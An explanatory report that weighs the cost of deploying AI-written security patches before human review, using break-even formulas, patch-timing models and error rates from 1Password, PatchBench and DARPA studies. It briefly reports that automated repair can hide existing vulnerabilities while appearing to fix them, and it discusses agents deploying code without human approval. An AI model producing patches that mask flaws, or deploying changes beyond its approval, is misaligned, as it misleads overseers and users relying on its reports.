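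CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had reached customers all over the world, because the company did not release this kind of update in stages. Many computers could no longer start normally, and staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses. This understates the worldwide loss because it leaves out smaller and foreign organisations. But the estimate comes from a model rather than the companies' accounts, and Parametrix sells insurance against outages, so it has a reason to emphasise their cost. Delta Air Lines put its own loss at about $500 million, but it was seeking compensation from CrowdStrike and so had an incentive to choose a high figure.

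The outage was so expensive because one fault reached millions of machines at once and nobody could undo it remotely. A staged release would have limited the damage even if no reviewer had noticed the fault. A bad patch to a single web service would cost very little by comparison, because its operator can withdraw it in minutes.

Failing to install a patch can also be expensive. In 2017 the credit-reporting company Equifax left a vulnerability in its web software open for more than two months after a patch became available, and attackers stole data on about 147 million people. Equifax later agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with US authorities. That figure excludes Equifax's other expenses and most of the harm to the people affected.

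### Two vulnerabilities compared

CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, let attackers run commands without logging in. Companies often connect this software directly to the internet. Mascellino reports that Google saw one group exploiting the flaw within four days of disclosure and five more within seven. An organisation that took the 9-day median to install the patch would have been open to attack by all six. Garrity cites a CISA directive that recommends patching within as little as three days when there is evidence of exploitation or other signs of high risk.

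By contrast, an attacker can trigger the PHP range() crash described earlier only by getting a program to call range() with an unusual combination of values. An outsider normally cannot do this if the application never passes users' input to range(). Even if it does, the known result is a crash, not control of the server.

The table shows how much the cost of delay can differ between these cases. The 0.05% for the average vulnerability comes from the calculation above, and the other probabilities and the losses are assumptions.

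| Vulnerability | Chance of a successful attack per week of delay | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondTrust flaw, internet-facing and under attack | 10% | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Average published vulnerability | 0.05% | $100,000 | $50 |
| range() crash, no route for users' input | 0.0001% | $10,000 | $0.01 |

With these numbers, a week of delay costs ten million times as much for the BeyondTrust flaw as for the range() crash. Using the average for every vulnerability would underestimate the cost for the BeyondTrust flaw by a factor of 2,000 and overestimate it for the range() crash by a factor of 5,000. Changing any of the assumptions tenfold would still leave a very large gap.

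## What correctness rate would justify deploying without review

An organisation that has estimated the harm from delay and from a bad update can compare the two to decide whether to wait. System administrators faced much the same choice with human-written patches, and researchers modelled it more than twenty years ago.

### The 2002 model of when to patch

*Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) works out how long an administrator should wait before installing a security patch. *When should one apply security patches?*, a news article about their model, points out that the usual advice to install immediately ignores the chance that the patch itself is broken.

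They compared two expected costs. Installing a patch costs the work of installation, plus the chance that the patch is faulty times the cost of recovering from it. This cost falls over time, because other users install the patch and discover its faults. Not installing it costs the chance of a break-in times the cost of recovering from one, and this rises as attackers learn about the vulnerability and share tools. The administrator should install the patch as soon as the first cost is no higher than the second:

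chance of a faulty patch × recovery cost + installation cost ≤ chance of a break-in × break-in cost

Suppose installing a patch is free, recovering from a faulty patch costs $10,000 and a break-in costs $50,000. On day 1, the patch has an 18% chance of being faulty and the chance of a break-in is 1%. Installing has an expected cost of $1,800 and waiting has an expected cost of $500, so the administrator waits. By day 10, the chances are 10% and 3% and the expected costs are $1,000 and $1,500, so the administrator installs the patch.

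Beattie and colleagues estimated how often patches are faulty by examining 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Suppliers had released patches for 112 of them and later revised or withdrew 20 (18%). Three of the 19 replacement patches were also faulty. Half of the faulty patches were discovered within 17.5 days, but the slowest took 500 days. Adam Shostack, one of the researchers, wrote on the Bugtraq mailing list that about one patch in six gets replaced, mostly within about 30 days.

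The chance of a break-in was much harder to estimate, because it depends on the site. For administrators who can't estimate it, Beattie and colleagues suggest a simpler rule of installing patches after either 10 or 30 days, because the discovery of faulty patches slowed noticeably at those points. They admit that their sample may be too small to locate these points reliably. They recommend immediate installation for sites that face a very high risk and can test patches themselves. In a footnote, they add that the delay would work less well if everyone followed their advice, since nobody would be finding the faults.

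An administrator should stop waiting once another day adds more attack risk than it removes in patch risk. This is not generally the day when the two cost curves cross, which is where Beattie and colleagues write that the total risk is lowest. Suppose the expected cost of a faulty patch starts at $100, falls by $5 a day until day 10 and then stays at $50, while the expected loss from attacks grows from zero by $2 a day. The curves cross on day 25, when the total is $100, but the total on day 10 is only $70.

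Their model would need changes to fit unreviewed AI patches. It assumes that an installed patch closes the hole, and it counts a patch that fails only as wasted time. Many AI patches leave the hole open. Waiting also helped administrators in 2002 because thousands of others were trying the same patch. If a company's AI agent patches the company's own code, nobody else is trying the patch, so waiting reveals nothing unless someone reviews the patch.

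### A break-even rule for AI patches

Suppose an organisation has an AI patch ready and a review will take T days. It can deploy the patch after the review, or it can deploy the patch now while someone reviews it and repair any errors on day T. Either way it has the same reviewed software from day T onwards, so the only difference is what happens before then.

If the organisation waits, the vulnerability stays open for T days. Let h be the daily chance that someone exploits it and L the loss if they do. The expected loss from waiting is then about hTL.

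If the organisation deploys first, it avoids this loss unless the patch gives no protection. Let p_i be the share of patches that give none. Deploying first then saves (1 − p_i)hTL on average. But a share p_b of patches fix the hole and break something users rely on, at a cost of B each until the repair. Another share, p_n, add a new hole, which has an expected cost of N before the review finds it. Deploying first is cheaper when

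(1 − p_i)hTL > p_b·B + p_n·N

The quality of the review does not affect this comparison, because an error that the reviewer misses remains in the software after day T under either option.

The table assumes h = 1%, T = 7 days and L = $1 million, so the expected loss from waiting a week is about $70,000. (This uses a 7% chance of exploitation over the week; the exact figure is 6.8%.) The table shows how high B can be before waiting becomes the better choice, leaving out new holes for now. It uses the average rates from the 1Password experiment and the rates of the best agent on PatchBench, the benchmark by Shen and colleagues.

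| Source of the rates | Patches that close the hole (1 − p_i) | Patches that close it but break behaviour (p_b) | Expected saving from deploying first | Highest B at which deploying first pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password, both models | 46.1% | 20.1% | $32,270 | About $160,000 |
| PatchBench, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.7% | 22.5% | $57,190 | About $254,000 |

Only 26% of 1Password's patches were clean fixes, but with these numbers, deploying such patches before review would still be worthwhile if those that break behaviour cost less than $160,000 on average. Incomplete patches do no extra harm in this calculation, because the vulnerability would have stayed open during review anyway.

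The lost VPN connections in the earlier example cost the company $20,000, well below both limits. Delta's claimed loss of $500 million from the CrowdStrike outage is about 2,000 times the higher limit. An organisation can lower B by releasing a patch gradually and making it easy to withdraw.

L and B can also be different kinds of harm. A break-in may expose private data, while a bad patch usually stops a service. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams later developed a model for large organisations that separates these harms, treating the arrival of a patch as a shock to both confidentiality and availability. A hospital might accept a higher risk of a data leak to keep its systems running, and a credit bureau might make the opposite choice. The break-even rule can represent both choices, but only if each organisation sets its own values for L and B.

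### Why no single correctness rate is enough

If a vulnerability has a daily chance of 1%, attackers are probably exploiting it already. The next table applies Codex's PatchBench rates to the three vulnerabilities from the previous section, again leaving out new holes.

| Vulnerability | Expected loss from a week's delay | Expected saving from deploying first | Highest B at which deploying first pays |
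|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondTrust flaw, internet-facing and under attack | $100,000 | $81,700 | $363,000 |
| Average published vulnerability | $50 | $41 | $180 |
| range() crash, no route for users' input | $0.01 | $0.008 | $0.04 |

The agent is equally accurate in every row. For the BeyondTrust flaw, deploying before review makes sense unless a broken feature would be very expensive. For the average vulnerability, a few hours of lost work would cost more than the early patch saves.

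The kind of error matters as much as the number of errors. Suppose two repair tools each get 60% of patches right, and a week's delay again costs $70,000. The first tool's wrong patches are incomplete but otherwise harmless, so deploying its patches before review saves $42,000 on average and costs nothing. The second tool's patches always close the hole, but 40% of them break behaviour at a cost of $500,000 each, so deploying them before review saves $70,000 and costs $200,000 on average.

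For a tool like the second one, the rule does give a minimum correctness rate of 1 − hTL/B. If a broken feature costs $1 million, at least 93% of patches must be correct. If it costs $10 million, the minimum is 99.3%. If it costs less than $70,000, deploying first is cheaper even if every patch breaks something. An organisation therefore needs to know p_i, p_b and p_n separately, and most studies don't report all three.

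### New holes

Underhill reports that 4.5% of the patches in the 1Password experiment added a vulnerability. The PatchBench results suggest a similar rate. Averaged over the 11 agents, about 4% of results failed the check for new sanitizer errors on harmless inputs, though an attacker may not be able to exploit every such error.

If the new hole is as easy to exploit as the old one and just as damaging, N is also $70,000. With p_n = 4.5%, new holes add $3,150 to the expected cost of deploying first. The highest acceptable B for 1Password's patches then falls from about $160,000 to $145,000. This slightly overstates the effect, because the 53.9% of patches counted as giving no protection already include the ones that closed the old hole and opened another.

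The result changes if the new hole is more serious than the old one. Suppose the old flaw exposes one service, while the new one lets outsiders into a database whose theft would cost $10 million. At the same daily chance of exploitation, N is $700,000 and the expected cost of new holes is $31,500. That uses up nearly all of the $32,270 saving, so deploying before review pays only if broken behaviour costs less than about $4,000.

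N should usually be lower than this during the first week, because attackers already know about the old hole but still have to find the new one. This assumes the review finds the new hole soon after deployment.

### False assurance

The rule assumes that an incomplete patch leaves the organisation no worse off than it was while waiting. That assumption is wrong if people become less careful once they believe the vulnerability is fixed.

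If a company can block 80% of attacks with a temporary firewall rule, its expected loss while it waits for review falls from $70,000 to $14,000. If it deploys an unreviewed patch and removes the rule, it faces the full risk whenever the patch gives no protection. At 1Password's rates, the expected loss from deploying first is $37,730, so waiting is better even if the patch never breaks anything. At Codex's rates, it is $12,810, so deploying first saves only $1,190, and the highest acceptable B drops from $254,000 to about $5,300.

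The company can avoid most of this problem by keeping the firewall rule until someone has reviewed the patch. The highest acceptable B at Codex's rates is then about $51,000. Beattie and colleagues left switching off a vulnerable service out of their model, arguing that an organisation that can do without a service while a patch is available probably shouldn't be running it at all. But a temporary block on a single feature can be cheap, and it gives the reviewer more time.

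Publishing an incomplete patch can also increase the number of attacks, as the previous section explained. If publication multiplies the daily chance of exploitation by k, an incomplete patch causes k times the expected harm of the unpatched hole. If we ignore other errors, deploying before review is worthwhile only if k is less than 1/p_i. That limit is 5.5 for Codex's patches and 1.9 for 1Password's. The limits are lower for an open-source project, because users who have not yet installed the patch also face the extra attacks.

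Attackers used to need weeks to turn a patch into an attack. Anthropic's researchers note that the WannaCry worm appeared 59 days after Microsoft's patch in 2017, and that 16 of 25 vulnerabilities in a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant took a month or more to exploit. At that speed, making a patch public a week before its review ends adds little risk. But in the PaperCut case described earlier, researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day, which suggests that this margin is disappearing.

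### If nobody reviews the patch later

If an organisation drops the review altogether, rather than postponing it as assumed so far, an incomplete patch can leave the security hole open for much longer than T days. In the record of human fixes, developers typically took six months to correct an incomplete fix.

At h = 1%, the chance that someone exploits an open hole within 180 days is 84%. With L = $1 million, the expected loss is about $451,000 at 1Password's share of unprotective patches and about $153,000 at Codex's. Waiting a week for a perfect review has an expected loss of about $68,000. Even if no patch broke anything, deploying without review would do better than waiting only if fewer than about 8% of patches were incomplete. For vulnerabilities with a much smaller daily chance of exploitation, the limit is close to T/180, or about 4%.

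Real reviewers miss errors, so waiting costs more than $68,000. A week's wait is worthwhile if reviewers catch at least 40% of the incomplete patches from Codex, or about 8% of those from 1Password. These figures assume that an incomplete patch leaves the risk unchanged. If an incomplete patch blocks the one attack in circulation, it reduces the risk, and reviewers would have to catch more errors to justify the delay.

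The comparison changes again if the organisation has no reviewer and is unlikely to get one, because the alternative to an unreviewed patch is then to leave the hole open for months. If that would last 180 days, deploying patches as unreliable as 1Password's would save about $385,000 on average, and B could be as high as $1.9 million. Many small open-source projects are close to this position. A patch that breaks behaviour is also less likely to go unnoticed than an incomplete one, because users complain.

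### How much evidence a threshold needs

Suppose an organisation will accept a certain kind of error in at most 1% of patches. It checks 300 patches and finds no such errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The organisation can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero.

If an organisation checks n patches and finds no errors, it can support an upper limit of about 3/n on the error rate. A 1% limit therefore requires about 300 patches, and a 0.1% limit requires about 3,000. If the organisation finds a single error, it needs about 475 patches to support the 1% limit.

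The limit on p_b depends on how much deploying first saves and how much a breakage costs. For the average vulnerability in the table above, deploying first saves $41. If a broken feature costs $20,000, p_b must be below about 0.2%, and establishing that takes roughly 1,500 patches without a breakage. For the BeyondTrust flaw, deploying first saves $81,700, so it would be worthwhile even if every patch caused a $20,000 breakage. The organisation would need no evidence about p_b, but it would still need to know whether the patches work.

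Generating the patches is cheap. In 1Password's experiment, an attempt cost $2.11 with one model and $2.81 with the other, including automatic validation, so 300 attempts would cost less than $850. But someone has to determine whether each patch is right. Experts spent 45 minutes per patch on the DARPA competition's vulnerabilities. At that rate, one expert would need almost six weeks to check 300 patches and more than a year to check 3,000.

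Automatic checks alone are faster but not accurate enough to establish a 1% limit. About 7% of the Codex patches that passed every PatchBench check were still incomplete, so an organisation relying on those checks could count 300 successes when about 20 of them were incomplete.

The 3/n rule also assumes that errors are independent. But *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* found bursts of wrong patches in the competition, and all 11 PatchBench agents failed on the same 67 of 213 tasks. Given their individual success rates, all 11 would have failed together on fewer than one task if their failures had been independent.

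Testing many patches for the same few vulnerabilities therefore adds much less evidence than the total suggests. In the extreme case, all patches for a vulnerability succeed or fail together. An organisation that tests 50 patches for each of six vulnerabilities and finds no errors then has six independent results rather than 300, and the upper limit on the error rate is 39%, not 1%. The same limit applies to 1Password's 6,080 patches for six vulnerabilities. Hussain complains that defenders had nonetheless used the study in their plans.

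The evidence also goes out of date. A new model may make different mistakes, so an organisation that switches models has to repeat much of the testing. Results from one kind of software or vulnerability also may not apply to another.

### Experts as final reviewers

Mierczuk and colleagues at 1Password want skilled engineers who know the code to oversee AI repair. They conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to change behaviour, add vulnerabilities or hide existing ones than to fix known vulnerabilities. Anthropic likewise advised keeping experts as the final reviewers for now. Richter (2026) argues in *AI needs to show its work before it can fix vulnerabilities* that autonomous repair requires transparency and verification.

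Trail of Bits applies this view in Patch the Planet, which takes a lot of expert labour. The company cleared the schedules of dozens of engineers, who covered 19 projects in the first week.

Critics reply that the case for human review rests on little evidence about human reviewers. flyingpenguin points out that 1Password's paper offers only its authors' impression that developers have a good chance of catching wrong guidance. The studies described earlier give this objection some support, since reviewers missed all 21 regressions that Trail of Bits later found in its merged patches.

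Mierczuk and colleagues also base their conclusion on the number of errors, without considering how much harm the errors do. Three-quarters of their patches were flawed, but an organisation under active attack could still gain by deploying them while an expert completes the final review. The calculations above support expert review much more strongly than they support waiting for it before deploying.

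A compromise is to have experts review only the doubtful patches. In *SecProbe* (2026), two automatic judges each scored 353 patches from 0 to 100, and a security expert examined a patch only if the scores differed by more than 20 points. The expert examined 41 patches (11.6%) and judged 29 of them incomplete. Eight of those 29 were among the 100 patches that had passed the tests.

This would leave experts about one patch in nine to review. But at least 8% of the test-passing patches were incomplete, and the true share may be higher because no expert examined the patches on which the judges agreed. The judges could also compare each patch with a reference fix, which would not exist for a new vulnerability.

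### Automation for simple kinds of fault

Another proposal is to drop review only for simple, well-understood faults. Wheeler writes that AI can be especially good at fixes confined to one place in the code, once someone has told it what needs fixing, but still advises developers to verify AI fixes. GitHub's Marcelo Oliveira, in the interview with Zorz described earlier, would expand automation only as results justify it.

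Evidence from the DARPA competition supports both sides. The two simpler agents that researchers tested on its vulnerabilities mostly succeeded on textbook cases, such as missing bounds checks and unsafe settings in software that reads XML files. A company could collect 300 results for one such fault far more easily than for vulnerabilities in general, and those results would be more comparable.

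But the agents also made mistakes on textbook faults. One patch to the document library PDFBox tightened some XML settings but missed a critical one. In shadowsocks, a patch for a simple buffer overflow included an extra statement that made part of the encoding code unreachable.

The organisation also has to judge whether a fault is simple before anyone has studied it. The mruby vulnerability looked like a missing check at the point where the program crashed, but the mistake was in the compiler. A rule allowing any check added at the crash point to skip review would have let the agent's incomplete patch through. Restricting automation to faults where the crash and the cause are close together would help, but a person or tool must first locate the cause correctly.

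### Automation under active attack

Some vendors go further and sell fully autonomous repair, in which an AI agent finds a bug and deploys the fix. Techstrong Learning's *Should You Allow Fully Autonomous AI Remediation?* (2026), the announcement of a vendor-sponsored online seminar, describes the appeal of this for teams overwhelmed by confirmed bugs. It also raises the objection that letting an agent deploy code on its own breaks with decades of practice in managing changes. Abbasi of Qualys, quoted in the previous section, argued for automation on the grounds that processes built on human approval can't keep up.

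A backlog is a weak reason to deploy without review. Most of the vulnerabilities in it resemble the average one in the table, for which deploying a patch a week early saves about $41. Evidence of attacks is a better reason, because it can raise the saving more than a thousandfold. Even then, the organisation should keep its temporary protections in place, review the patch soon after deployment and be able to withdraw it quickly.

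An urgent attack can also lead a supplier with many customers to deploy a patch too early. Suppose a supplier has 10,000 customers and expects attackers to break into 2% of them during the week a review would take, at a cost of $1 million each. Deploying a Codex-quality patch immediately would prevent about $163 million of the expected $200 million in losses. But if a behaviour-breaking patch stopped every customer's system at a cost of $100,000 each, the expected damage would be $225 million, so the supplier should wait. If the supplier could send the patch to a tenth of its customers a day before the rest, and any serious fault would show up within that day, the expected damage would fall to about $22 million and deploying before review would be better.
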